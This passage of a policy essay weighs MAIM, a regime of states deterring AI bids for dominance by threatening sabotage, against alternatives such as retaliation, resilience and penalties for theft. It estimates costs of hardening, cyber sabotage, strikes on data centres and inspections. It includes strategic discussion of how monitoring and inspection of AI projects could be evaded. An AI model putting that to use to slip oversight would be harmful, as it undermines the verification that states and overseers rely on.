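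Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop the race. Rivals can push a racing state towards safer methods by tying their threats to the riskiest ones, especially an intelligence recursion. They can also use early, limited sabotage to show the state how seriously they take the matter. This is a fair answer if the aim is to make a race slower and less reckless, but it is a less convincing reason to expect that states won't race.

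The critics also doubt that rivals would know when to act. MIRI thinks a recursion could plausibly move too fast for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months or years. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state has to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one.

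Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with espionage and moving to formal inspections later. That would break the circle, but only while the projects are insecure enough to spy on. MIRI suggests setting the limit much earlier, for example at the number of advanced chips in one place. This would also place fewer demands on a company's network security, because outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre without reading anyone's files.

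### Retaliation and resilience as alternatives

Wildeford and Delaney describe a policy nearly the opposite of MAIM, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide their progress, and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They admit this is risky but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits. The threat of retaliation is already somewhat credible, since American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

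A threat to retaliate can protect even a project with poor security, and the government bears the cost instead of the company. The supporter of MAIM who commented on the article called such threats "effective hardening" and thought them plausible but destabilising. If a rival believed the threat, it would have to choose between accepting defeat and starting a much larger conflict.

The three RAND critics worry most about war by mistake. As Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither would have reliable enough intelligence to justify starting a war. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, in what the critics called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

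Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that clear escalation steps, regular talks and inspections make a mistaken attack less likely. They are right that a frightened state might attack whether or not anyone has a theory of deterrence, but the critics' point also applies to how states prepare. A policy of keeping projects easy to attack and telling rivals that attacking them can be legitimate could well make an attack more likely during a false alarm.

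Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse, harden and defend its own so that a surprise attack would achieve little. The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment at which a rival has to act or lose everything. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want to prevent conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

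Resilience is much easier to combine with ordinary security than MAIM is. Measures against thieves, outages and saboteurs all contribute to resilience, so a company doesn't have to consider whether a good defence might alarm a foreign government. Resilience would still be expensive, since dispersed and hardened data centres go well beyond what customers require.

### The cost of hardening as a deterrent

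Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat of sabotage slows a racing state even if nobody carries it out, because the state has to spend heavily on hardening, which leaves less for research. Delaney similarly notes that hardening takes time, effort and money, and that China could catch up in the meantime.

The argument holds only for defences the state wouldn't otherwise buy. A state that wants to dominate through AI has an especially strong reason to prevent theft, since a stolen copy could eliminate its lead. It would probably pay for vetting, secure chips and an air gap even if no rival threatened sabotage.

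Suppose, with invented figures, that a racing state spends 30 units on hardening: 12 on network and staff security that it also needs against theft, 3 on digital defences that help only against sabotage, and 15 on underground buildings. The threat of sabotage then accounts for 18 of the 30 units. If rivals threaten only cyberattacks, the state can leave out the buildings, and the threat accounts for just 3 of the remaining 15. The claim that the threat of sabotage adds a lot to the defender's spending therefore depends on physical threats, which are also the most dangerous to make.

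Hardening also lowers the chance that sabotage succeeds. In the earlier example, a successful project is worth 100 to the state and attempting it costs 5. If rivals have a 96 percent chance of stopping the project, the state expects to lose 1 by trying. Suppose hardening costs 3 more and reduces that chance to 80 percent. The state now expects to gain 12, so paying for hardening has made the race more attractive. The added cost deters the state only if hardening is very expensive or doesn't work well. Hardening could still slow the project down, and that part of the claim holds up best.

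Hendrycks and Khoja also see hardening as a signal. If a state hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, they say, rivals have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. The signal is weaker when more harmless projects use the same defences. Suppose 10 percent of projects are bids for dominance, and 90 percent of those are heavily hardened. If 10 percent of the other projects are also heavily hardened, a hardened project has a 50 percent chance of being a bid for dominance. If 60 percent of the others are, because their owners fear thieves or their own models, the chance falls to about 14 percent.

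An underground data centre is a better signal than an air gap, because few companies have an ordinary reason to build one. A refusal to negotiate may be a better signal than either.

### Penalties for theft and sabotage

A government can also deter attacks on its AI companies by threatening to punish the attacker. Gekker and colleagues, in their July 2026 agenda, call for an American strategy that would respond to the theft of weights or an attack on AI infrastructure with measures such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. According to the agenda's summary, the experts they consulted ranked this first in importance among all priorities, but the chapter on it lists it as tenth. No US government office is responsible for such a strategy, and foreign states might reasonably conclude that the risk of an attack is acceptable.

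The proposal has two parts. A detailed, largely classified policy would help officials match their response to the attack, so that they might treat the theft of weights differently from sabotage or pressure on a company's staff. A shorter public statement would leave the exact response vague. Gekker and colleagues think the government could do this without new technology, and that even partial success would be worthwhile.

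If attackers face penalties, a company can harden its projects as much as it likes, and it may need less hardening. In Ebel and Mitra's example, where the prize is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, the attacker gives up once its chance of success falls to about 9.5 percent. Suppose each attempt also brings an expected penalty of four times its cost. The attacker then gives up at about 39 percent, which much weaker defences could achieve.

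An attacker's expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Gekker and colleagues say the US government can usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove in public. A theft that nobody notices brings no penalty. This policy therefore mainly requires a company to have good logs and monitoring and to report promptly to the government, most of which it needs to do anyway.

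Sanctions might well discourage a state that steals models to save money, but they are less likely to stop one that expects superintelligence to end its independence. Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). But stronger threats bring back the danger of escalation. Gekker and colleagues caution that publicly naming AI projects as strategic assets could advertise their value and weakness.

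A government would find it hard to combine this policy with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotaging a bid for dominance as self-defence, while the agenda proposes penalties for sabotaging American AI projects. The United States could try to punish theft and tolerate sabotage aimed at an intelligence recursion. But an intruder in a company's network might be preparing either, and the company has to remove the intruder before it knows which.

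## The added cost of a deterrence regime, item by item

A state can accept MAIM, which means giving up any bid for dominance, leaving its AI projects open to sabotage and perhaps letting inspectors in. Or it can defy its rivals by continuing the bid and hardening its projects. The table compares the costs for a company that starts near SL3. The last column shows what the company would have bought anyway, for routine reasons or to stop theft.

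| Item | Accepting the regime | Defying it | Already covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | SL3 or SL4 | SL5, plus defences specific to sabotage | All or most of it if accepting; most of SL5 if the company already fears theft by states |
| Physical protection | Fences, guards, cameras | Air defence, thick concrete, underground halls | Fences, guards, cameras, backup power |
| Siting | Above ground, far from cities and military bases | Scattered, or inside mountains | Very little |
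| Inspection | Inspectors, cameras, meters, strong weight security | None, though rivals will spy harder | Part of the weight security |
| Losses from sabotage | Small, unless a rival raises a false alarm | Weeks to years of delay | Backups and checkpoints reduce them |
| Risk of escalation | An attack by mistake | A preventive attack, possibly war | Nothing |

A state that accepts also loses whatever it hoped to gain by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, however, that mutual deterrence slows both sides, so the state needn't fall behind its rivals. The state can also keep selling ordinary AI services, since Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish data centres that only serve consumers from dangerous projects.

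### Cyber defence for a $50 billion project

Suppose a project spends $50 billion a year, of which 2 percent, or $1 billion, goes on routine security. Suppose also that defending its networks against states costs a further 5 percent, or $2.5 billion, and that the restrictions slow its research by 10 percent. If we value lost research at what the project pays for it, the slowdown costs another $5 billion.

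If the project upgrades its security only because rivals threaten sabotage, the regime adds $7.5 billion a year. If it would have upgraded anyway to stop states from stealing its weights, the regime adds only the small cost of defences that help solely against sabotage. For example, if the project spends $15 billion a year on computing for training, repeating 1 percent of that work on a separate system costs $150 million a year.

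The size of the slowdown matters a lot when sabotage is the only motive. The table values the slowdown in two ways, at the project's own spending and at the price of catching up by buying more computing power. The second method assumes that the project spends $30 billion of its budget on computing and that algorithms keep improving at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported.

| Research slowdown | Lost research, valued at cost | Extra computing to catch up | Regime's added cyber cost |
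|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $2.5 billion |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $1.6 billion | $4.1–5 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | $3.3 billion | $5.8–7.5 billion |
| 20% | $10 billion | $6.9 billion | $9.4–12.5 billion |
| 30% | $15 billion | $11 billion | $13.5–17.5 billion |

The assumed $1 billion for routine security seems plausible. If the project's staff cost $10 billion a year, RAND's suggested minimum of 5 percent for security would come to $500 million. That would leave another $500 million for tools and outside services.

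The $2.5 billion for defence against states looks too low. If the project spends $15 billion on computing for training and another $15 billion on running models, even Asad and Grunseid's more favourable results for confidential computing imply a loss of computing worth between $1.65 billion and $2.4 billion. That would leave little of the $2.5 billion for shielded buildings, vetting and guards, unless the 10 percent slowdown already includes some of the loss.

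Nobody seems to have measured how much the full set of restrictions slows research. OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026 lasted about 4 percent of a year but affected only part of the company's research.

A project that accepts the regime might even spend less on security. Suppose the risk of theft alone would justify the upgrade to SL5, at $7.5 billion a year, but the government asks the company not to upgrade, to avoid alarming rivals. The company saves that money but runs a greater risk of theft. If a theft would cost it $50 billion, it saves money overall only if forgoing the upgrade raises the yearly chance of theft by less than 15 percentage points. The risk of theft may be considerable, since 21 of 27 people in the 2024 workshop poll published by Dean agreed that a state would most likely steal an advanced model's weights from an American company before 2030.

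### Bunkers, concrete and air defence

A state that defies its rivals may also have to protect its buildings from missiles, which network security doesn't stop. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most ambitious option, a data centre deep underground. They estimate that it would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be very hard to expand if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could still recruit insiders, hack the network or sabotage the site during construction.

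The estimate covers the whole project, including its chips, and has no breakdown, so we can't tell from it how much the digging adds. For a rough comparison, the first gigawatt of a large AI campus in the United Arab Emirates costs $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. At that price, 5 gigawatts above ground would cost $150 billion. If the same capacity underground cost $300 billion, building underground would add $150 billion, or $15 billion a year over ten years. That is twice the cyber cost in the main example, though the $300 billion is only a guess at what "several hundred" means for a site of this size.

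Money is also less of an obstacle than it may have seemed in 2025. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The extra years needed to build underground may matter more, because a state competing for dominance could lose the race in that time.

Recent wars have shown how exposed ordinary data centres are. In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings, disrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The attacks disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon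 data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

Six months later Amazon said it couldn't restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, so an ordinary precaution had prevented much of the harm to them. Backups would also preserve an AI company's model, but the company would still have to replace any chips it lost.

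In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres owned by the Russian internet company Yandex. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that they housed supercomputers with American chips that Russia can't easily replace. Days later Ukraine hit another data centre that was still under construction, which supports the point that a half-built bunker would be vulnerable. Neither Iran nor Ukraine was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence, so these attacks are evidence of what strikes can do to data centres, but not of whether the threat of strikes would deter a state.

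Six people familiar with the UAE's plans for its campus told Reuters that the country was revising them. Several said it would probably spread most of the campus across several sites, and might put some buildings underground and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. Reuters couldn't determine how much the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

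The Emirati officials had a reason for hardening that was unrelated to MAIM. In a region at war, a company may need dispersed sites and air defence just to get insurance and keep its customers, in which case a deterrence regime adds less. Companies in most other places have no such reason. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes data centre operators buying guards, cameras, fingerprint or face scanners and, in some cases, their own electrical substations. These keep out trespassers and reduce outages, but a former federal prosecutor told Bloomberg that a data centre can do very little about a bomb from a fighter jet.

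Protection against drones may also do little against a major power. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Almost all the cost of protecting against such missiles is therefore an added cost of defying the regime.

A state that accepts the regime has different reasons to care about where it builds data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites, so that an attack wouldn't endanger a city. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where inspectors might see too much. The UAE campus is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has targeted during the war, so it doesn't meet the second recommendation and was probably at greater risk from the start. Remote sites may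 need new power lines, but the largest campuses need so much land and electricity that some companies would choose them anyway.

### How much sabotage might cost

Hardening reduces losses from sabotage but doesn't eliminate them. Dean forecast in April 2025 how much the leading American and Chinese AI projects would slow each other down through cyberattacks:

| Date | Slowdown of the American project | Slowdown of the Chinese project |
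|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1% | 2% |
| April 2027 | 2% | 3% |
| August 2027 | 3% | 10% |
| December 2027 | 5% | 40% |

The gap at the end of 2027 comes mainly from an assumed American lead in hacking. In the forecast, the best American model can by then handle hacking tasks 50 times as long as the best Chinese model can. Dean based this partly on a poll of ten people at a security workshop. Their answers suggested that the American model would need to handle tasks about 23 times as long for the United States to gain an extra month's lead within three months, a slowdown of roughly a third.

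The Chinese project loses 40 percent even though its researchers work under extreme security in a single air-gapped zone. A state that hardens would therefore have to pay for its defences and still bear some losses. For a $50 billion project, a 5 percent loss is worth $2.5 billion a year and a 40 percent loss $20 billion. These losses come on top of the 10 percent slowdown from the defences.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. They describe how much a rival holds back the growth in research speed, in a scenario where AI makes American research a thousand times faster by December 2027. The forecast is also inconsistent, since a worked example implies a 10 percent slowdown for the American project in August 2027, while the table has 3 percent. The more useful finding is that the slowdown depends heavily on which state is better at hacking, so two states with the same defences could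 be slowed by very different amounts.

Military strikes could cause much longer delays, roughly one to five years in a 2026 model of strikes on AI computing sites. The model sets the amount of computing power needed to train a superintelligent AI, with an allowance for better algorithms. It then projects how much computing power the United States and China will have, removes whatever an attack destroys, and calculates how much later each country would reach that amount.

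The results depend on what the attacker hits:

- **Existing data centres.** Destroying even 90 percent of a country's AI computing power causes only a short delay, because each year's new chips add more than the last.
- **Chip factories.** The longest delay is nearly ten times greater, but only if the attack comes early, when there is less evidence that the project is dangerous.
- **Both.** The longest possible delay is not much greater than from hitting the factories alone, but the attack remains effective for longer.
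- **Both, with repeated strikes on new data centres.** This works best, but it amounts to a long war.

In these cases, no attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three years. The defender can also nearly cancel the effect of a single combined strike on data centres and chip factories by giving 90 percent of its surviving computing power to its leading AI company.

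The model assumes that the defender keeps building as fast as before, although private investors might well stop paying for data centres that missiles could destroy. It also leaves out attacks on researchers and other targets besides computing power. Both choices tend to understate the delay. But the attacker would have to hit dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country, and might fail to destroy many of them.

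If we value delay the same way as the research slowdown, a one-year delay would cost our project $50 billion and a five-year delay $250 billion, on top of the lost buildings and chips. If the chance of such an attack were 2 percent a year, the expected cost of delay would be $1 billion to $5 billion a year.

### Why inspection needs strong weight security

Inspection could reduce the chance of an attack by showing rivals that a project is harmless. Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and measure how much power and data a site uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also requires continuous checks on how the chips are used. If the inspectors can't be confident that a group of chips is being used only for permitted work, the owner has to switch those chips off. The draft is for a ban on superintelligence,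 so a deterrence regime might need less inspection.

A hundred inspectors at $500,000 a year each would cost $50 million, or 0.1 percent of our project's budget. Idle chips would cost more. If inspections stopped work for 1 percent of the year, the project would lose research worth $500 million.

The cost could rise as AI training becomes more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that when a dangerous model needs fewer chips, more people can break the rules and inspectors have to watch more sites. They report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A project the size of our example would be easy to find, but satellites might miss a later, secret project that needed fewer chips because it used better algorithms.

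Inspection also requires strong weight security when the rules cover how a state uses a finished model. Scher and Thiergart explain that inspectors then have to know about every running copy. If someone can secretly take the weights to another data centre, watching the first one proves little. The owner therefore has to keep the weights inside a few monitored buildings, as it would to prevent theft.

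Companies may adopt such security for their own reasons, so this part of the cost of inspection is shared. But ordinary protection against theft only has to satisfy the owner. For inspection, the company also has to convince foreign inspectors that its own staff, perhaps acting on government orders, can't move a copy of the model. It may have to let outsiders examine its defences, and that information would be very useful to a spy.

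A limit on outgoing data could serve both ordinary security and a deterrence regime. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting small groups of chips, for example 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry a model's written answers but not the large updates that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. It would also slow down anyone copying the weights. They expect such limits to have little effect on services that produce text, but companies might have to stop generating images on those chips.

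The inspectors could also leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that those who see a company's code might have to live on site for a while and have little contact with home. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems could eventually check the code instead and report only whether the project obeys the rules. That would protect secrets better, but both countries would first have to trust the same AI system.

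### The bill for one project

This rough yearly bill for the $50 billion project uses the 10 percent research slowdown, the guess of $15 billion a year for going underground, and Dean's range of 5 to 40 percent for losses from sabotage. The figures are in billions of dollars and leave out military strikes.

| Item | Accepts, with inspections | Defies, and theft already justifies SL5 | Defies, and only sabotage justifies SL5 |
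|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence and slower research | 0–7.5 | 0.15 | 7.5 |
| Inspectors and idle chips | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Underground buildings | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Losses from cyber sabotage | About 0 | 2.5–20 | 2.5–20 |
| Total | About 0.6–8 | About 18–35 | 25–42.5 |

The first column has a range because inspections may require the company to protect its weights to roughly the SL5 standard. This would add no cost if the company had already done so to stop theft, but otherwise it could cost as much in cyber defence as hardening would.

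If a project goes underground, the total depends fairly little on whether the risk of theft already justifies its cyber defences. The difference is larger if rivals threaten only cyberattacks and the project can stay above ground. At the lower rate of losses, defying them then costs about $2.7 billion a year if the risk of theft already justifies the upgrade, and $10 billion if it doesn't.

These totals exclude the risk of war, which falls on everyone, not just the project. Hardening against cyberattacks could raise that risk by leaving rivals with missile strikes as their only threat, as *Against racing to AGI* also warns. Suppose a war would cost $10 trillion and hardening raises the yearly chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point. That adds an expected cost of $10 billion a year, more than the entire cyber upgrade. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that change in risk. If MAIM's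 supporters are right that accepting the regime makes war less likely, a reduction of the same size would more than pay for the inspections and the security they require.
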